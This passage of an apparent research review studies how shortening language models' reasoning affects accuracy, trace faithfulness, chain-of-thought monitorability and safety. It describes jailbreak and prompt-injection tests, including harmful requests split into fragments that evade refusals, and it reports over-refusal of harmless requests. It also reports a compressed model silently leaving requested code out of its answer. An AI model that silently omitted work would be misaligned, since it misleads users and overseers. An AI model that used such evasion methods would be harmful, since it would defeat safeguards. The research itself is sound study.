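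Short-3@k preserves some of the signal from disagreement among traces. If the answers don't depend on length, the first three traces to finish will disagree about 70% of the time on the less consistent question and 14% of the time on the other. So disagreement among three traces is a much weaker warning sign than a close split among eight.

Guan and colleagues ran 32 traces of Qwen3-8B on each problem, pooled the solutions, and based the confidence in each solution on how many traces had found it. On the timetable problems, this reduced the calibration error from 77 points to 64 and raised the share of solutions found from 10% to 50%. Returning only the trace with the median confidence instead increased the error to 81 points.

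All the traces can share a mistake, so agreement among them doesn't prove the answer is correct. Byerly and Khashabi (2026) found that voting made models less accurate on tasks with long inputs. The traces had the same position bias, so combining them reinforced the error. In such cases an 8–0 vote may reflect the model's bias more than the correctness of the answer, and an operator who treats the vote as certain will be more overconfident than one who saw a single trace.

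## Length pressure in training

The first-finish rule doesn't change the model, but a developer can also train the model to produce short traces, by penalizing length or by fine-tuning it on short examples.

Developers penalize length both to save money and to keep reasoning traces from growing needlessly. *Ring-Zero* (2026), which covers the training of a trillion-parameter model, reports that traces kept getting longer when nothing in the training controlled their length, even on simple questions that the model already answered correctly on the first attempt. Some of what a length penalty removes may therefore be text that earlier training added for no benefit.

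### A reward for short correct traces

Arora and Zanette (2025), in *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently*, proposed a penalty that applies only to correct answers. The model writes several traces for a question, and each earns the reward

R = accuracy × (1 − α·σ(z))

Accuracy is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The standardized length z is how many standard deviations the trace's length is above or below the average for correct traces on the same question. The sigmoid function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) rises from 0 to 1 as z increases. The developer sets the strength of the penalty with α, which is at least 0 and less than 1. A right answer of average length earns 1 − α/2. Even an extremely long right answer earns more than 1 − α, so a right answer always earns more than a wrong one.

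Suppose α is 0.4 and the model writes four traces, three of them right:

| Trace | z | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, 4,000 tokens | −1.22 | 0.91 | +0.41 |
| Right, 6,000 tokens | 0 | 0.80 | +0.27 |
| Right, 8,000 tokens | +1.22 | 0.69 | +0.12 |
| Wrong, 3,000 tokens | – | 0 | −0.80 |

The advantage is a trace's reward minus the average reward of the other three. Training makes traces with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Here, all three correct traces have a positive advantage, and the shortest of them has the largest. The wrong trace has a negative advantage even though it is the shortest of the four.

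If the 3,000-token trace had also been correct, the advantages from shortest to longest would be +0.14, +0.08, −0.05 and −0.17. With every answer correct, the advantages would depend only on length, and training would make the two longest traces less likely. If one of those was long because the model checked its result, the check would have lowered its advantage. With α at 0.4, training can make a correct trace less likely only when more than about three-quarters of the group is correct. The pressure against long, correct reasoning therefore applies to questions that the model usually answers correctly, including any where a rare mistake would be serious.

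Arora and Zanette trained two models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. In the larger model, which has 7 billion parameters, setting α to 0.2 cut tokens by 83% on the grade-school problems of GSM8K and by 27% on AIME 2024, where accuracy dropped by 4%. They suggest that the savings were larger on easy problems because the original model wasted more tokens there. Based on the arithmetic above, the savings may also have been larger because easy problems produce the groups in which nearly every trace is right.

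The rest of the training procedure can change the strength of the penalty without the developer intending it. GRPO, the algorithm behind DeepSeek-R1, divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Suppose every trace is right and the rewards are spread evenly between 1 − α and 1. Their mean is 1 − α/2 and their standard deviation is α/√12, so the shortest trace has an advantage of

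(α/2) / (α/√12) = √3

When the model always gets a question right, dividing the advantages by the standard deviation of the rewards cancels out α, the weight of the length penalty. A penalty of 1% then pushes the model toward shorter reasoning as strongly as one of 40%. When Arora and Zanette included this division, traces became much shorter and accuracy fell sharply, so they left it out.

### Penalties on every answer

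*ShorterBetter* penalizes right and wrong answers alike. Yi, Wang and Li (2025), in *ShorterBetter*, take the shortest correct trace in each group of eight as the target length. The reward is

r = α · accuracy − β · |length − target|

If no trace in the group is correct, the target is the group's average length, so that training favours neither long nor short traces. Yi and colleagues set β to 0.001 and tried α at 1 and 2. With α at 2, a correct answer adds 2 points to the reward, and every 1,000 tokens away from the target subtracts 1.

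In the first group above, the target is 4,000 tokens. The three correct traces earn 2, 0 and −2 points, and the wrong trace earns −1. The wrong 3,000-token trace scores higher than the correct 8,000-token one, which cannot happen under Arora and Zanette's reward. Because the target is a minimum, one lucky trace can set it for the whole group.

Despite this, the method did well on benchmarks, with traces 50% to 80% shorter. On AIME problems, the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 36.7% to 53.3% while its average output fell from 11,400 tokens to 5,300. On a set of Olympiad problems, accuracy fell from 52.0% to 50.7% as output fell from 7,800 tokens to 3,400. Part of the AIME gain may come from the tests' 16,000-token limit. The original model's average of 11,400 tokens suggests that it often reached that limit, and a model that writes less will finish more of its answers.

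Yi and colleagues also found that the trained models' traces contained less repetition, fewer alternatives and less of what the researchers call excessive self-verification. Premise 3 predicts this loss of checking. Final-answer scores can show that the lost checks mattered little on those problems, but not whether they would have mattered on others.

Leaving wrong answers out of training can be worse than penalizing them. Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of Efficient Reasoning*, trained a small model with a simple reward of 1 for a right answer of at most 4,000 tokens and 0 for anything else. They then repeated the training with certain traces excluded, so that these had no influence in either direction:

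| Traces excluded | Traces that earned 1 | Traces that earned 0 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Short right | Long right, all wrong | Shorter traces, stable training |
| All wrong | Short right | Long right | Collapse |
| Long right and short wrong | Short right | Long wrong | Collapse |
| All long | Short right | Short wrong | Long traces, almost all wrong |
| Long right | Short right | All wrong | Slightly longer traces, higher accuracy |

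In both cases of collapse, the traces became drastically shorter and the model stopped reasoning altogether. Wu and colleagues call this the "short is correct" trap. Every trace that earned 1 was short and every trace that earned 0 was long, so the model could earn the reward by being brief, whether or not it was right. Short wrong answers are the only counterexamples to "short is correct", and both failed versions had excluded them. Arora and Zanette's penalty avoids the trap because it keeps wrong answers in the group with a reward of 0.

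The choice of questions matters for a similar reason. When Wu and colleagues trained only on questions the model got right at most half the time, reasoning collapsed again, which they attribute to too few traces being rewarded. Training only on the easier questions was stable, and the model did about as well on AIME 2025 as after training on all the questions. In *Shorten After You're Right*, Yuan, Xie and colleagues also penalize length only in correct traces, arguing that penalizing it indiscriminately can destabilize training and discourage exploration.

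### How far the shortening can go

A test with a tight token limit can hide the damage from a strong length penalty. Wu and colleagues tested their models with limits from 2,000 to 32,000 tokens. The most aggressive penalty they tried gave the best results at 2,000 tokens, because the model had learned to fit its reasoning within that limit. A developer who tested only at 2,000 tokens would have chosen this model, even though its reasoning had collapsed at 32,000.

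*On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) compares several ways of controlling length on three small models. Accuracy was highest at an intermediate length in both mathematics and programming. But the accuracy of each model's most common answer kept rising with length, even where the accuracy of a single answer levelled off or fell.

These two results can both be true if longer reasoning makes a model's answers more varied. Suppose that with short traces a model gives one wrong answer 55% of the time and the right one 45% of the time. With long traces, it gives the right answer 40% of the time and three different wrong ones 20% of the time each. A single long trace is less likely to be right than a single short one, but a majority vote over long traces would usually pick the right answer. A developer who tunes the length penalty to improve the accuracy of single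 answers may therefore make the model worse for operators who use voting.

Wu and colleagues' own recipe limits traces to 4,000 tokens while they are being sampled for training. It shortened the traces of seven Qwen3 models by 14% to 47% without lowering their average accuracy on AIME 2025. The share of problems solved at least once in eight attempts rose for two models, stayed level for two and fell for three, with the largest drop from 83.3% to 76.7%. That drop is only two of the 30 problems, too few to show that the models had lost alternative ways of solving a problem.

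A model trained to reason more briefly on one subject also does so on others. Wu and colleagues trained only on mathematics and saw nearly the same pattern on programming tasks, and Yi and colleagues found shorter traces on general-knowledge and logic questions. A developer who penalizes length on competition problems should therefore expect the model to reason less about drug doses as well.

### Fine-tuning on selected traces

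A developer can also select traces by length and train the model to imitate them. Hassid and colleagues fine-tuned three versions of a model, using the shortest, the longest or a random one of ten traces per question. The version trained on the shortest traces averaged 57.9% on mathematics, only 1.6 points above the version trained on random traces (56.3%), and the version trained on the longest averaged 56.0%. Arora and Zanette fine-tuned models on the shortest correct trace out of eight, and found that reinforcement learning with their penalty gave better accuracy for the same number of tokens.

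In other experiments, longer examples worked better. In July 2025, researchers trained small models from scratch to find the shortest path through a graph. With the same number of training tokens, models trained on longer traces that included backtracking did better on new graphs than models trained on traces that followed the most efficient procedure. Padding the traces with arbitrary repetition did not produce this benefit, so length alone was not the cause. The longer traces moved in small, predictable steps, which may have made them easier to learn.

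NaturalThoughts, a collection of a strong model's traces that appeared in the same month, showed that smaller models learned more per example from difficult questions that called for a variety of reasoning strategies. This result also counts against choosing the shortest traces, but it concerns the choice of questions, whereas Hassid and colleagues chose among traces for the same question. A developer could follow both findings by collecting hard questions and keeping a fairly short correct trace for each.

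### Side effects outside mathematics

In early 2026, two researchers looked for side effects of Arora and Zanette's reward. They trained Qwen3-4B and an 8-billion-parameter Nvidia model on 2,400 mathematics problems, with eight traces per problem and α as high as 0.4. For some tests, they also used the 7-billion-parameter models that Arora and Zanette had trained. Qwen3-4B's accuracy on AIME 2025 held up, though they checked it with only one attempt per problem at each stage.

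In one test, Qwen3-4B had to count the spelling errors in a 2,500-token text that contained only one, "independant". Before training, it gave the right count in 94% of 100 attempts, by writing out each word and checking it. After training with α at 0.4, it was right 84% of the time. In half of the failures, it had gone through the text paragraph by paragraph instead and found no errors.

The model adopted the quicker method at the start of the trace, so the penalty did more than shorten the end of its reasoning. The model could still check each word, since it returned to the old method when the researchers asked it to think step by step. The drop is about 2.3 standard errors, which is suggestive but not conclusive. The test can't separate the effect of the penalty from that of the training as a whole, because it uses the model before any of this training as the baseline.

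In a programming test, the model had to turn one method of a class into a separate function and return the complete revised code. The researchers used a more heavily compressed version of Qwen3-4B, with a further 60 training steps at α = 0.6. Accuracy fell sharply on two of the tasks. The model wrote the new function correctly and began to copy out the class, but often stopped where the old method had been, leaving out everything after it.

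None of the missing methods needed changes. When the researchers reordered the code so that a later method did need editing, performance recovered completely. They conclude that the model skipped copying but did the essential work. But the request was for all of the code, and a user who replaced a file with the model's answer would lose working code. Reading the traces would not have helped, since a language model used as a judge found no sign in them that the model had decided to omit anything.

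The researchers also gave the models 2,500 requests for help with fraud and deception. After training with the penalty, all three models gave more terse refusals and fewer that explained the reason. Terse refusals rose by roughly 5 percentage points for Qwen3-4B, 8 for the distilled model and 3 for Nvidia's. Compliance rates changed only slightly, and not in a consistent direction. The penalty here mostly removed explanations, which can matter to a person with a legitimate reason for asking.

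Ordinary conversation showed no such change. The researchers compared Qwen3-4B's answers to 100 real user requests after training with and without the penalty. A judge model, shown only the answers, checked them for invented facts, confusion, hostile tone, and too much or too little information. The two versions were very similar. But a test of 100 requests could easily miss a fault as rare as the omission of code.

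All the models in these tests had 8 billion parameters or fewer. The most compressed one wrote about 15% as many tokens as the original Qwen3-4B, and the researchers could not shorten its output further without damaging its abilities. A larger model might identify when a shortcut is risky or find shortcuts that are harder to detect.

### Whether traces still reveal the reasons for an answer

A trace is faithful if it reflects what led the model to its answer. Researchers often test this by adding a hint to a multiple-choice question, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is B. If the model answers B with the hint but not without it, the hint probably caused the change, and a faithful trace should mention it.

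Arora and Zanette found that their penalty made traces less faithful by this test. Among answers that switched to the hinted option, 62% of traces mentioned the hint before training with the penalty. The share fell to 48% at α = 0.1 and was about 52% at α = 0.2 and 0.4. A model without reasoning training mentioned the hint in 30% of cases. Training at α = 0.4 also cut the average number of backtracks per trace from 19.1 to 6.4 and the average number of checks from 4.6 to 1.2.

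One study of side effects found the opposite. In all three models it tested, reasoning traces became more faithful as the penalty shortened them.

The difference lies mainly in what counts as faithful. Arora and Zanette searched for keywords, so any trace that named the hint passed. The later experiment used a language model as judge, which passed a trace only if it gave the hint as a reason for the answer. A trace that reads "the professor thinks it is B, but I should work this out for myself" and then arrives at B would pass the keyword search but fail the stricter test.

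Both results can therefore hold for the same model. For example, among 100 answers that switch to the hinted option, 62 traces might mention the professor before training, and 20 of those might acknowledge relying on the hint. After training, 52 might mention the professor and 30 might acknowledge relying on the hint. The first measure would have fallen and the second would have risen. The later experiment found this kind of reversal in Arora and Zanette's own trained models. Its measure based on mentions matched their published rates within the margin of error for all but one model, while its stricter measure rose with α. The rates also depended heavily on where in the prompt the hint appeared.

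Shorter traces accounted for only about 41% of the rise in faithfulness. The researchers estimated this by calculating how faithful the original Qwen3-4B would have been if its traces had matched the lengths of those from the most heavily penalized version. They also asked the models afterwards whether the hint had influenced the answer. The penalized model was more likely to say that it had, even when judging a trace written by the original model. The researchers found no convincing explanation for either result.

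The stricter measure gives an overseer the better test of whether a trace contains the real reason for an answer. But a bare mention of the hint is also useful, because the overseer learns that the hint was present and might have affected the answer. Current evidence suggests that a length penalty makes bare mentions rarer and open admissions more common, at least in small models answering multiple-choice questions.

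An overseer must also be able to follow the trace, a separate property that *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) calls legibility. Longer traces seem to be more useful to overseers. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) measured how well a second model could detect deception, cheating or reliance on a hint by reading the first model's trace, and found that detection generally improved as models reasoned for longer. A small model at high effort could match the ability of a larger one at low effort and be easier to monitor, though it used more computing power. These comparisons varied how much the models reasoned when answering and did not test the effect of penalizing length in training. The accompanying paper, *Monitoring Monitorability*, names length penalties as one possible reason for traces to become less informative, but does not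 present this as a measured effect. In two of OpenAI's large training runs, reinforcement learning did not noticeably reduce what overseers could detect. When a short trace reveals too little, an overseer can ask the model a follow-up question and read the new trace, which OpenAI found helped most at low effort.

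## Safety-relevant questions

Premise 4 is that less deliberation gives worse answers to questions where a wrong or overconfident answer can hurt someone. Mathematics benchmarks can't test this, because a model given a risky request has to decide whether to help as well as what to say.

A model can err by helping with something harmful or by refusing something harmless, which researchers call over-refusal. In *Read the Scene, Not the Script*, Wu, Quan and colleagues (2025) give the example of a model that won't explain how to kill (stop) a Python process because of the word "kill". A model that refused everything would never give harmful help, so a fall in harmful answers is evidence of better judgement only if over-refusal hasn't risen.

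There are good reasons to expect deliberation to help. A model may recognize the harm in a request only after combining several facts. It may need to work out how a rule applies to a case. And to tell a risky request from an innocent one, it may have to look past the wording and consider what would happen if it answered.

### Harm that has to be inferred

In *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026) built a test in which no single passage states the harmful request. They split each of 100 harmful requests from a standard collection into two to four fragments, placed these at random points in long book extracts, and asked the model a neutral question that it could answer only by combining the fragments. As a control, they also inserted each request whole. A judge model scored every response from 1 to 5 for how fully it met the original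 request, and they counted any score below 5 as safe.

When a harmful request appeared whole, the 15 models tested gave safe responses at least 95% of the time on average, even in texts of 64,000 tokens. When the request was split into fragments, the average was 55% with no surrounding text, 43% with 16,000 tokens of it and 42% with 64,000. The models could usually put the fragments together. Given harmless requests split in the same way, gpt-oss-20b reconstructed them 95% to 100% of the time, but it often failed to refuse the harmful ones.

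Fu and colleagues then varied the effort setting of gpt-oss-120b. Overall, they report that safe responses rose from 27.0% at low effort to 64.6% at medium and 80.4% at high. They also give figures for two of the three text lengths:

| Surrounding text | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72% | 91% | 92% |
| 64,000 tokens | 12% | 40% | 63% |

The overall figure of 27.0% safe responses at low effort doesn't fit the figures for individual lengths. If 72% of responses were safe at one length and 12% at another, the third length would have to be below zero for the three to average 27.0%. Either one of the numbers is wrong or the average is not a simple one. The improvement still appears at both lengths, and it is much larger in the long texts, where most responses remained unsafe at medium effort.

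The reasoning traces suggest that higher effort helped because the model recognized harm more often. With texts of 16,000 tokens, gpt-oss-20b averaged 311 characters of reasoning at low effort, or a few sentences. In 73% of its responses, it combined the fragments and complied without recognizing the result as harmful. At high effort it averaged 3,884 characters, and this failure fell to 13%. Responses that gave a warning but helped anyway fell from 20% to 10%.

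Fu and colleagues treat the effort setting as a diagnostic tool, not a defence. More effort might also change how often the model corrects itself, how it phrases responses and how readily its safety training takes effect. Their analysis of the reasoning traces is observational, and they could study only models with an effort setting and visible reasoning.

The effort experiment also included no harmless requests, so its results could reflect either better recognition of harm or a general readiness to refuse. In another of their experiments, two versions of a 7-billion-parameter model with extra safety training gave safe responses to 82% and 55% of the fragmented requests, compared with 34% for the original. But they also refused 41% and 36% of harmless requests, compared with 1.6% for the original.

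### Clear rules and vague ones

Early evidence that reasoning makes models safer came from OpenAI's *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya et al., 2025), which tested o1-preview and o1-mini, two of the first reasoning models. In some tests, the model had to do arithmetic while ignoring planted text that pushed it towards a wrong answer. In others, it had to answer a question from a web page that contained planted instructions. As the models reasoned for longer, the planted text usually succeeded less often, and in many cases its success rate approached zero. The researchers had not trained the models against these particular attacks.

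In those tests the rule was clear, and so was whether the model had broken it. But longer reasoning made little difference when the model was asked to help with wrongdoing and an attacking program could keep rewording the request. Zaremba and colleagues think this is partly because a reworded request may no longer break the model's policy, even though the grader still counts an answer as a failure. They compare the model to a judge, who can apply a clear law more reliably with more time but needs more than time to decide what a vague law should mean.

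They also had forty people try to make o1-preview break its content rules at five levels of reasoning, without telling them which level they faced. The testers found 20 successful prompts at each level, and the researchers tried those prompts at the other four:

| Reasoning level | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average attempts per success | 11.0 | 16.8 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 22.6 |
| Prompts from other levels that worked | 36% | 30% | 21% | 20% | 19% |

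The lowest level was the weakest on both measures, and the benefit of going higher was uneven. Prompts from other levels worked about as often at level 3 as at level 5, so a moderate cut from the highest level would have made little difference on this measure.

Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) later found much the same division in open models. *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* tested 12 models with budgets from 100 to 16,000 reasoning tokens. The software made a model answer when it reached the budget and added "Wait" if it began to finish early, which is closer to a deadline than an effort setting is. As the budget grew, the rate at which QwQ-32B ignored planted instructions rose from 35% to about 75%, and the rate at which it protected a secret in its instructions rose from about 60% to 80%. But refusals of plainly harmful requests barely changed, and Qwen3-8B refused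 about 70% of them at every budget.

A tight deadline could do real damage when a model reads untrusted documents and must keep applying a rule from its instructions, but it might not change how the model answers someone who openly asks for help with a crime.

Long traces carry a separate risk if other people can read them. Suppose each token has a 1 in 10,000 chance of beginning something unsafe, such as a secret from the model's instructions. A 500-token trace will then contain unsafe material about 5% of the time, and a 10,000-token trace 63% of the time. Wu, Xiang and colleagues found a similar pattern when they graded the reasoning instead of the final response. For a 14-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, the share of traces unaffected by planted instructions fell from about 90% at the smallest reasoning budget to below 20% at the largest. Many companies hide the trace,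 which removes much of this risk, but the owner of an open model may display it.

Extra reasoning also helps less when a model misreads its input. OpenAI tested a version of o1 on images that researchers had altered slightly to make models misidentify them. The images fooled it 46% of the time, and still fooled it 39% of the time at the highest level of reasoning. McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Get RICH or Die Scaling*, propose that extra reasoning helps mainly when training has already prepared the model for the kind of input it faces. To test this, they took a model that reads images and retrained its image-processing component to withstand such alterations. Longer reasoning helped the retrained model a lot and the original only a little. One altered picture showed a weevil, a beetle with a long snout. The retrained model mentioned the snout 28 times in its reasoning, but the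 original concluded that there wasn't one and misidentified the insect.

### Decisions that precede the reasoning

The best evidence against premise 4 suggests that models often settle on refusal or compliance before they start reasoning. In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) tested four open reasoning models on 2,500 harmful prompts and several thousand harmless ones. They trained a simple classifier to predict, from a model's internal state at the first token of its reasoning trace, whether it would eventually refuse. Given one response that ended in refusal and one in compliance, the classifier ranked them correctly 84% to 95% of the time, while the first word itself predicted almost nothing.

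They then measured how much the rest of the trace could change. For each prompt they sampled eight traces, cut each one after a fifth of its length, and drew eight final responses from that point. If a share q of those responses are refusals, their measure of uncertainty is

4q(1 − q)

The score equals 1 when refusal and compliance are equally likely, and 0 when the outcome is fixed. The average was below 0.2 for every model. A trace that leads to refusal 95% of the time scores 0.19, so on average the outcome was close to settled. But some traces could still have been undecided. If 85% of traces were completely settled and the other 15% were evenly balanced, the average score would be only 0.15, and the balanced traces might be the ones that most needed more thought.

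The traces often looked more deliberative than they were. Many had one sentence leaning towards refusal and a later one leaning towards helping. In about 74% of these reversals, at least 95% of the responses sampled from the point just before the change already had the same outcome, either refusing or helping.

Reasoning changed some decisions to help or refuse but didn't improve them overall, since no model did better on both harmless and harmful requests. Ri and colleagues compared 32 responses per prompt with thinking on and 32 with it off. The majority decision stayed the same for 70% to 97% of prompts, depending on the model and the type of prompt. With thinking on, Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think and Phi-4-Reasoning became more willing to help with both kinds of request, while gpt-oss-20b became more likely to refuse both.

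This weakens the result on reasoning effort and fragmented requests, which also came from gpt-oss models. If reasoning makes these models refuse more requests of all kinds, some of the rise in safe responses may reflect extra caution instead of better recognition of harm. Extra caution probably doesn't explain the whole rise, because the reasoning traces identify the harm at high effort but not at low effort.

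The two studies also used different tasks. A model can often classify a request while reading it if the request is all in one place. Harm scattered through a long document may be harder to recognize until the model has written down what the fragments mean together, so Premise 4 is more plausible for documents, computer code and other long inputs than for a single direct question.

Training experiments also suggest that direct requests need little deliberation. *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that fine-tuning on short examples of safety reasoning could work as well as fine-tuning on long ones. The extra considerations in the long examples rarely changed the judgement of whether a request was harmful. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) reports that adding "Let's think step by step" to prompts had a small and inconsistent effect on models that refused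 too many harmless requests.

The content of a model's reasoning may matter more than its length. Wu, Quan and colleagues gave two small models a safety instruction in their prompts, then replaced it with one that told them to consider the consequences of answering. One model then answered 50% of harmless but alarming requests, up from 46%, and the other answered 64%, up from 60%. With no safety instruction, they answered 66% and 79%, so the new instruction reversed only part of the drop caused by the original one.

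Longer reasoning can also do harm. Gema and colleagues found tasks on which it lowered accuracy, and *Does Deeper Reasoning Compromise Alignment?* (2026) reports that very long reasoning can weaken refusals.

### Shorter reasoning and apparent safety

An earlier experiment set reasoning lengths directly. Balaji, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Safety and Skill Reasoning of Large Reasoning Models*, trained models with 1.5 and 8 billion parameters to give safe responses while reasoning for a requested number of tokens. They tested the models on 60 harmful requests at target lengths of 512, 1,024, 2,048 and 3,600 tokens, and found that safety improved as the target length increased.

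This weakly supports premise 4. With one response to each of 60 requests, a score of 40% has a margin of error of about 12 points either way. Meta's Llama Guard 3 both scored the responses and supplied the reward in training, so the models may have learned to satisfy that particular judge. Because every request was harmful, a model that simply refused more often at longer targets would have looked safer.

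Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shorter, but Still Trustworthy?*, tested a wider range of methods for shortening traces. They compared each modified model with its original on 400 harmful requests. These are some of the results:

| Model | Average trace, tokens | Safe responses |
|---|---|---|
| **Qwen3-8B, original** | 682 | 68.8% |
| Trained to a requested length (L1) | 553 | 58.8% |
| Less important tokens skipped (TokenSkip) | 500 | 65.3% |
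| Told to be concise | 880 | 63.0% |
| **DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, original** | 1,378 | 71.5% |
| Merged with another model (TA method) | 438 | 75.2% |
| Merged with another model (TIES method) | 439 | 64.0% |
| Trained to prefer good short responses | 376 | 82.2% |
| **QwQ-32B-Preview, original** | 1,718 | 64.2% |
| Pruned | 847 | 54.2% |

With 400 requests, each score has a standard error of about 2.3 points. The ten-point drops for L1 and the pruned QwQ model are therefore unlikely to be due to chance, but TokenSkip's drop could be. L1 also raised the share of harmful tasks that Qwen3-8B completed from 55.5% to 61.7% in a test where the model could use software tools.

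Trace length alone can't explain these results. The two merged models wrote traces of almost the same length, yet one was 11 points safer than the other. The safest model in the table had the second-shortest traces among the models built on the same base. Telling Qwen3-8B to be concise made its traces on these requests longer and its responses less safe.

Zeng and colleagues suggest two ways in which shortening could reduce safety. Retraining might overwrite what the model learned in safety training, or a short trace might leave no room to reconsider. Because the two merged models write traces of similar length, the first explanation seems more important, at least for them. The direction of causation is also uncertain, because refusing more readily may itself shorten a model's traces.

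Shortening also had mixed effects on overconfidence. Zeng and colleagues asked questions that the accompanying text didn't answer and counted how often the model's response stated that the answer was missing. After L1 training, this rate rose slightly for Qwen3-8B, from 75.8% to 79.0%, but fell from 51.0% to 34.6% for the much smaller DeepScaleR-1.5B, whose traces on these questions shrank from 1,125 tokens to 395.

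A safety score can also improve because the model has become less capable. In *On the Efficiency-Safety Dilemma in Large Reasoning Models*, Yang, Cao and colleagues (2026) studied three ways to make a reasoning model more efficient without asking it to reason less: storing its parameters with less precision, removing some of them, and discarding part of its memory of earlier tokens. They then sent the model requests designed to get past its refusals and rated the harmfulness of its responses from 0 to 5.

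Yang and colleagues found that models refused less often under compression methods that discard memory, even though their harmfulness ratings fell. The models tried to comply more often but produced useless answers. For an 8-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, one such method cut the harmfulness rating from 2.92 to 0.68 and the AIME score from 47% to 20%.

A model's confusion offers little protection against harmful answers, since a better version of the same model might succeed. Tests of short reasoning can therefore overstate safety if they count every unsuccessful answer as safe, because a trace cut off halfway may produce harmful advice that doesn't work. In the experiment with fragmented requests, counting failed attempts as safe should have made low effort look safer than it was, so such attempts are unlikely to explain the improvement at high effort.

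### Which response finishes first

None of these studies tested selection among complete responses to the same request, which is how the first-finish rule works. The rule's effect on safety depends on which kind of response tends to be short.

Refusals are usually shorter than other responses. Wu, Quan and colleagues tested 12 models on 600 requests and found that refusing typically halved the length of a response. In Llama models, refusals were 5% to 6% as long as normal responses. Reasoning models also wrote shorter traces when they refused, though the difference was smaller. Training with a length penalty made terse refusals more common in small models.

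Refusals differ in quality, too. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) classifies the responses of many models to harmful requests. The models complied fully 17% of the time, complied partially 4% of the time, and declined 77% of the time. A safety filter blocked the rest. Refusals without a reason made up 23% of the grounds for declining. The models declined 95% of requests about violent crime but only 47% of requests for specialized advice, where a careful partial answer is often the most useful response.

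Suppose a person with a cold asks how many paracetamol tablets they can take today, and mentions in passing that they have already taken a cold remedy. Many such remedies contain paracetamol, and too much of it can damage the liver. Imagine that the model gives three types of response:

- In 20% of traces, it declines to give medical advice and says nothing else.
- In 30%, it gives the usual daily limit and overlooks the remedy.
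- In 50%, it notices the remedy, explains that the limit covers both products and tells the person to check the packet.

The table shows what the first-finish rule would return with four traces, for three sets of lengths. Every response of a given type has the same length:

| Length in tokens: refusal / overlooks remedy / notices remedy | Refusal | Overlooks remedy | Notices remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
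| Any lengths, one trace | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| 300 / 600 / 1,500 | 59% | 35% | 6% |
| 600 / 300 / 1,500 | 18% | 76% | 6% |
| 300 / 2,500 / 1,500 | 59% | 1% | 40% |

The model has the same habits in all three sets of lengths. In the first set, the rule picks a refusal whenever at least one of the four traces is a refusal, which has probability 1 − 0.8⁴, or 59%. It picks the careful answer only if all four traces are careful, which has probability 0.5⁴, or 6%. In the second set, the dangerous answer is the shortest and becomes the usual result. In the third, when the model overlooks the remedy, it writes a long timetable of doses, so the rule almost eliminates the dangerous answer.

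Two rules that give nearly identical results in mathematics could have opposite effects on safety if only one counts the length of the final answer. Suppose one trace contains 100 tokens of reasoning followed by 1,200 tokens of harmful instructions, while another contains 900 tokens of reasoning that identifies the danger, followed by a 50-token refusal. First Finish Search counts both reasoning and answer tokens, so it returns the refusal after 950 tokens. Short-1@k counts only reasoning tokens, so it returns the harmful instructions.

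First Finish Search probably increases refusals of openly harmful requests, because refusals are shorter than detailed instructions, and this would make a system safer in the narrow sense. It probably also increases refusals of requests that only sound dangerous and replaces careful partial answers to borderline requests with bare refusals. This last problem may be growing as developers train models to give partial answers. OpenAI trained o3 to refuse, but according to *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) it trained GPT-5 Thinking to give the most helpful response it safely could.

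The greatest danger would come from requests whose risk the model notices late or not at all. It is uncertain how often models recover after noticing a risk late. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) examined reasoning on 1,000 harmful prompts and found that most leading models stayed safe throughout. When the reasoning did turn harmful, the final answer was usually harmful too. If late recoveries are rare, the first-finish rule would discard few of them on prompts like these. The fragmented requests suggest that it could discard more when the harm is hard to see.

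All of this is inference, since no published study appears to have tested a first-finish rule on a safety benchmark. Research on stopping a single trace early has a similar gap. Nguyen and colleagues list whether each of 18 earlier studies of such methods tested mathematics, science, general questions, programming or factual accuracy. The list has no category for harmful requests, and none of the 18 studies used a dedicated test of factual accuracy.

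A first test would need little new computing, because Ri and colleagues have already generated 32 responses to each of thousands of harmful and harmless prompts. If they kept the lengths, they could draw groups of four or eight responses, take the shortest from each group, and compare the rates of harmful help and over-refusal among these with the rates among randomly chosen responses. To detect a loss of careful partial answers, someone would also have to label those separately, because the study labeled responses only as refusal or compliance.

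## Stopping rules that allow for difficulty and stakes

Premise 5, that compute-aware rules act alike on all questions, is true of a fixed deadline but not of rules that respond to the question. Most research on early stopping aims to make rules respond to a question's difficulty. Very little of it addresses how much harm a wrong answer would do.

### What a deadline cuts off

Carlon, Ginis and Algaba (2026), in *Shorter Reasoning, Earlier Answers?*, stopped models at fixed points and made them answer from what they had written so far. They used GPQA Diamond and 500 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects. On MMLU-Pro, Qwen3-14B was right 50.4% of the time with no reasoning, 60.0% with a limit of 512 tokens, 70.8% with 2,048, 76.6% with 8,192 and 76.8% with no limit. The 8,192-token limit therefore lowered average accuracy by only 0.2 points, while the 512-token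 limit lowered it by 16.8.

They recommend reporting four measures separately:

- how often the model has finished with the right answer by the deadline
- how often it is right when the software makes it answer at the deadline
- how two settings compare when neither has finished
- how much probability the model gives to the right option

Carlon and colleagues compared finished low- and medium-effort traces from two gpt-oss models with high-effort traces cut off at the same length. The lower-effort answers were right more often, by 14.5 to 26.3 points. With a fixed limit of 512 tokens, most of the advantage came from cases where the lower-effort trace had finished and the high-effort one had not. When both were unfinished, their accuracy did not reliably differ. High effort could still be more accurate if allowed to finish, but an operator who combines it with a tight deadline may get reasoning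 that never reaches a conclusion.

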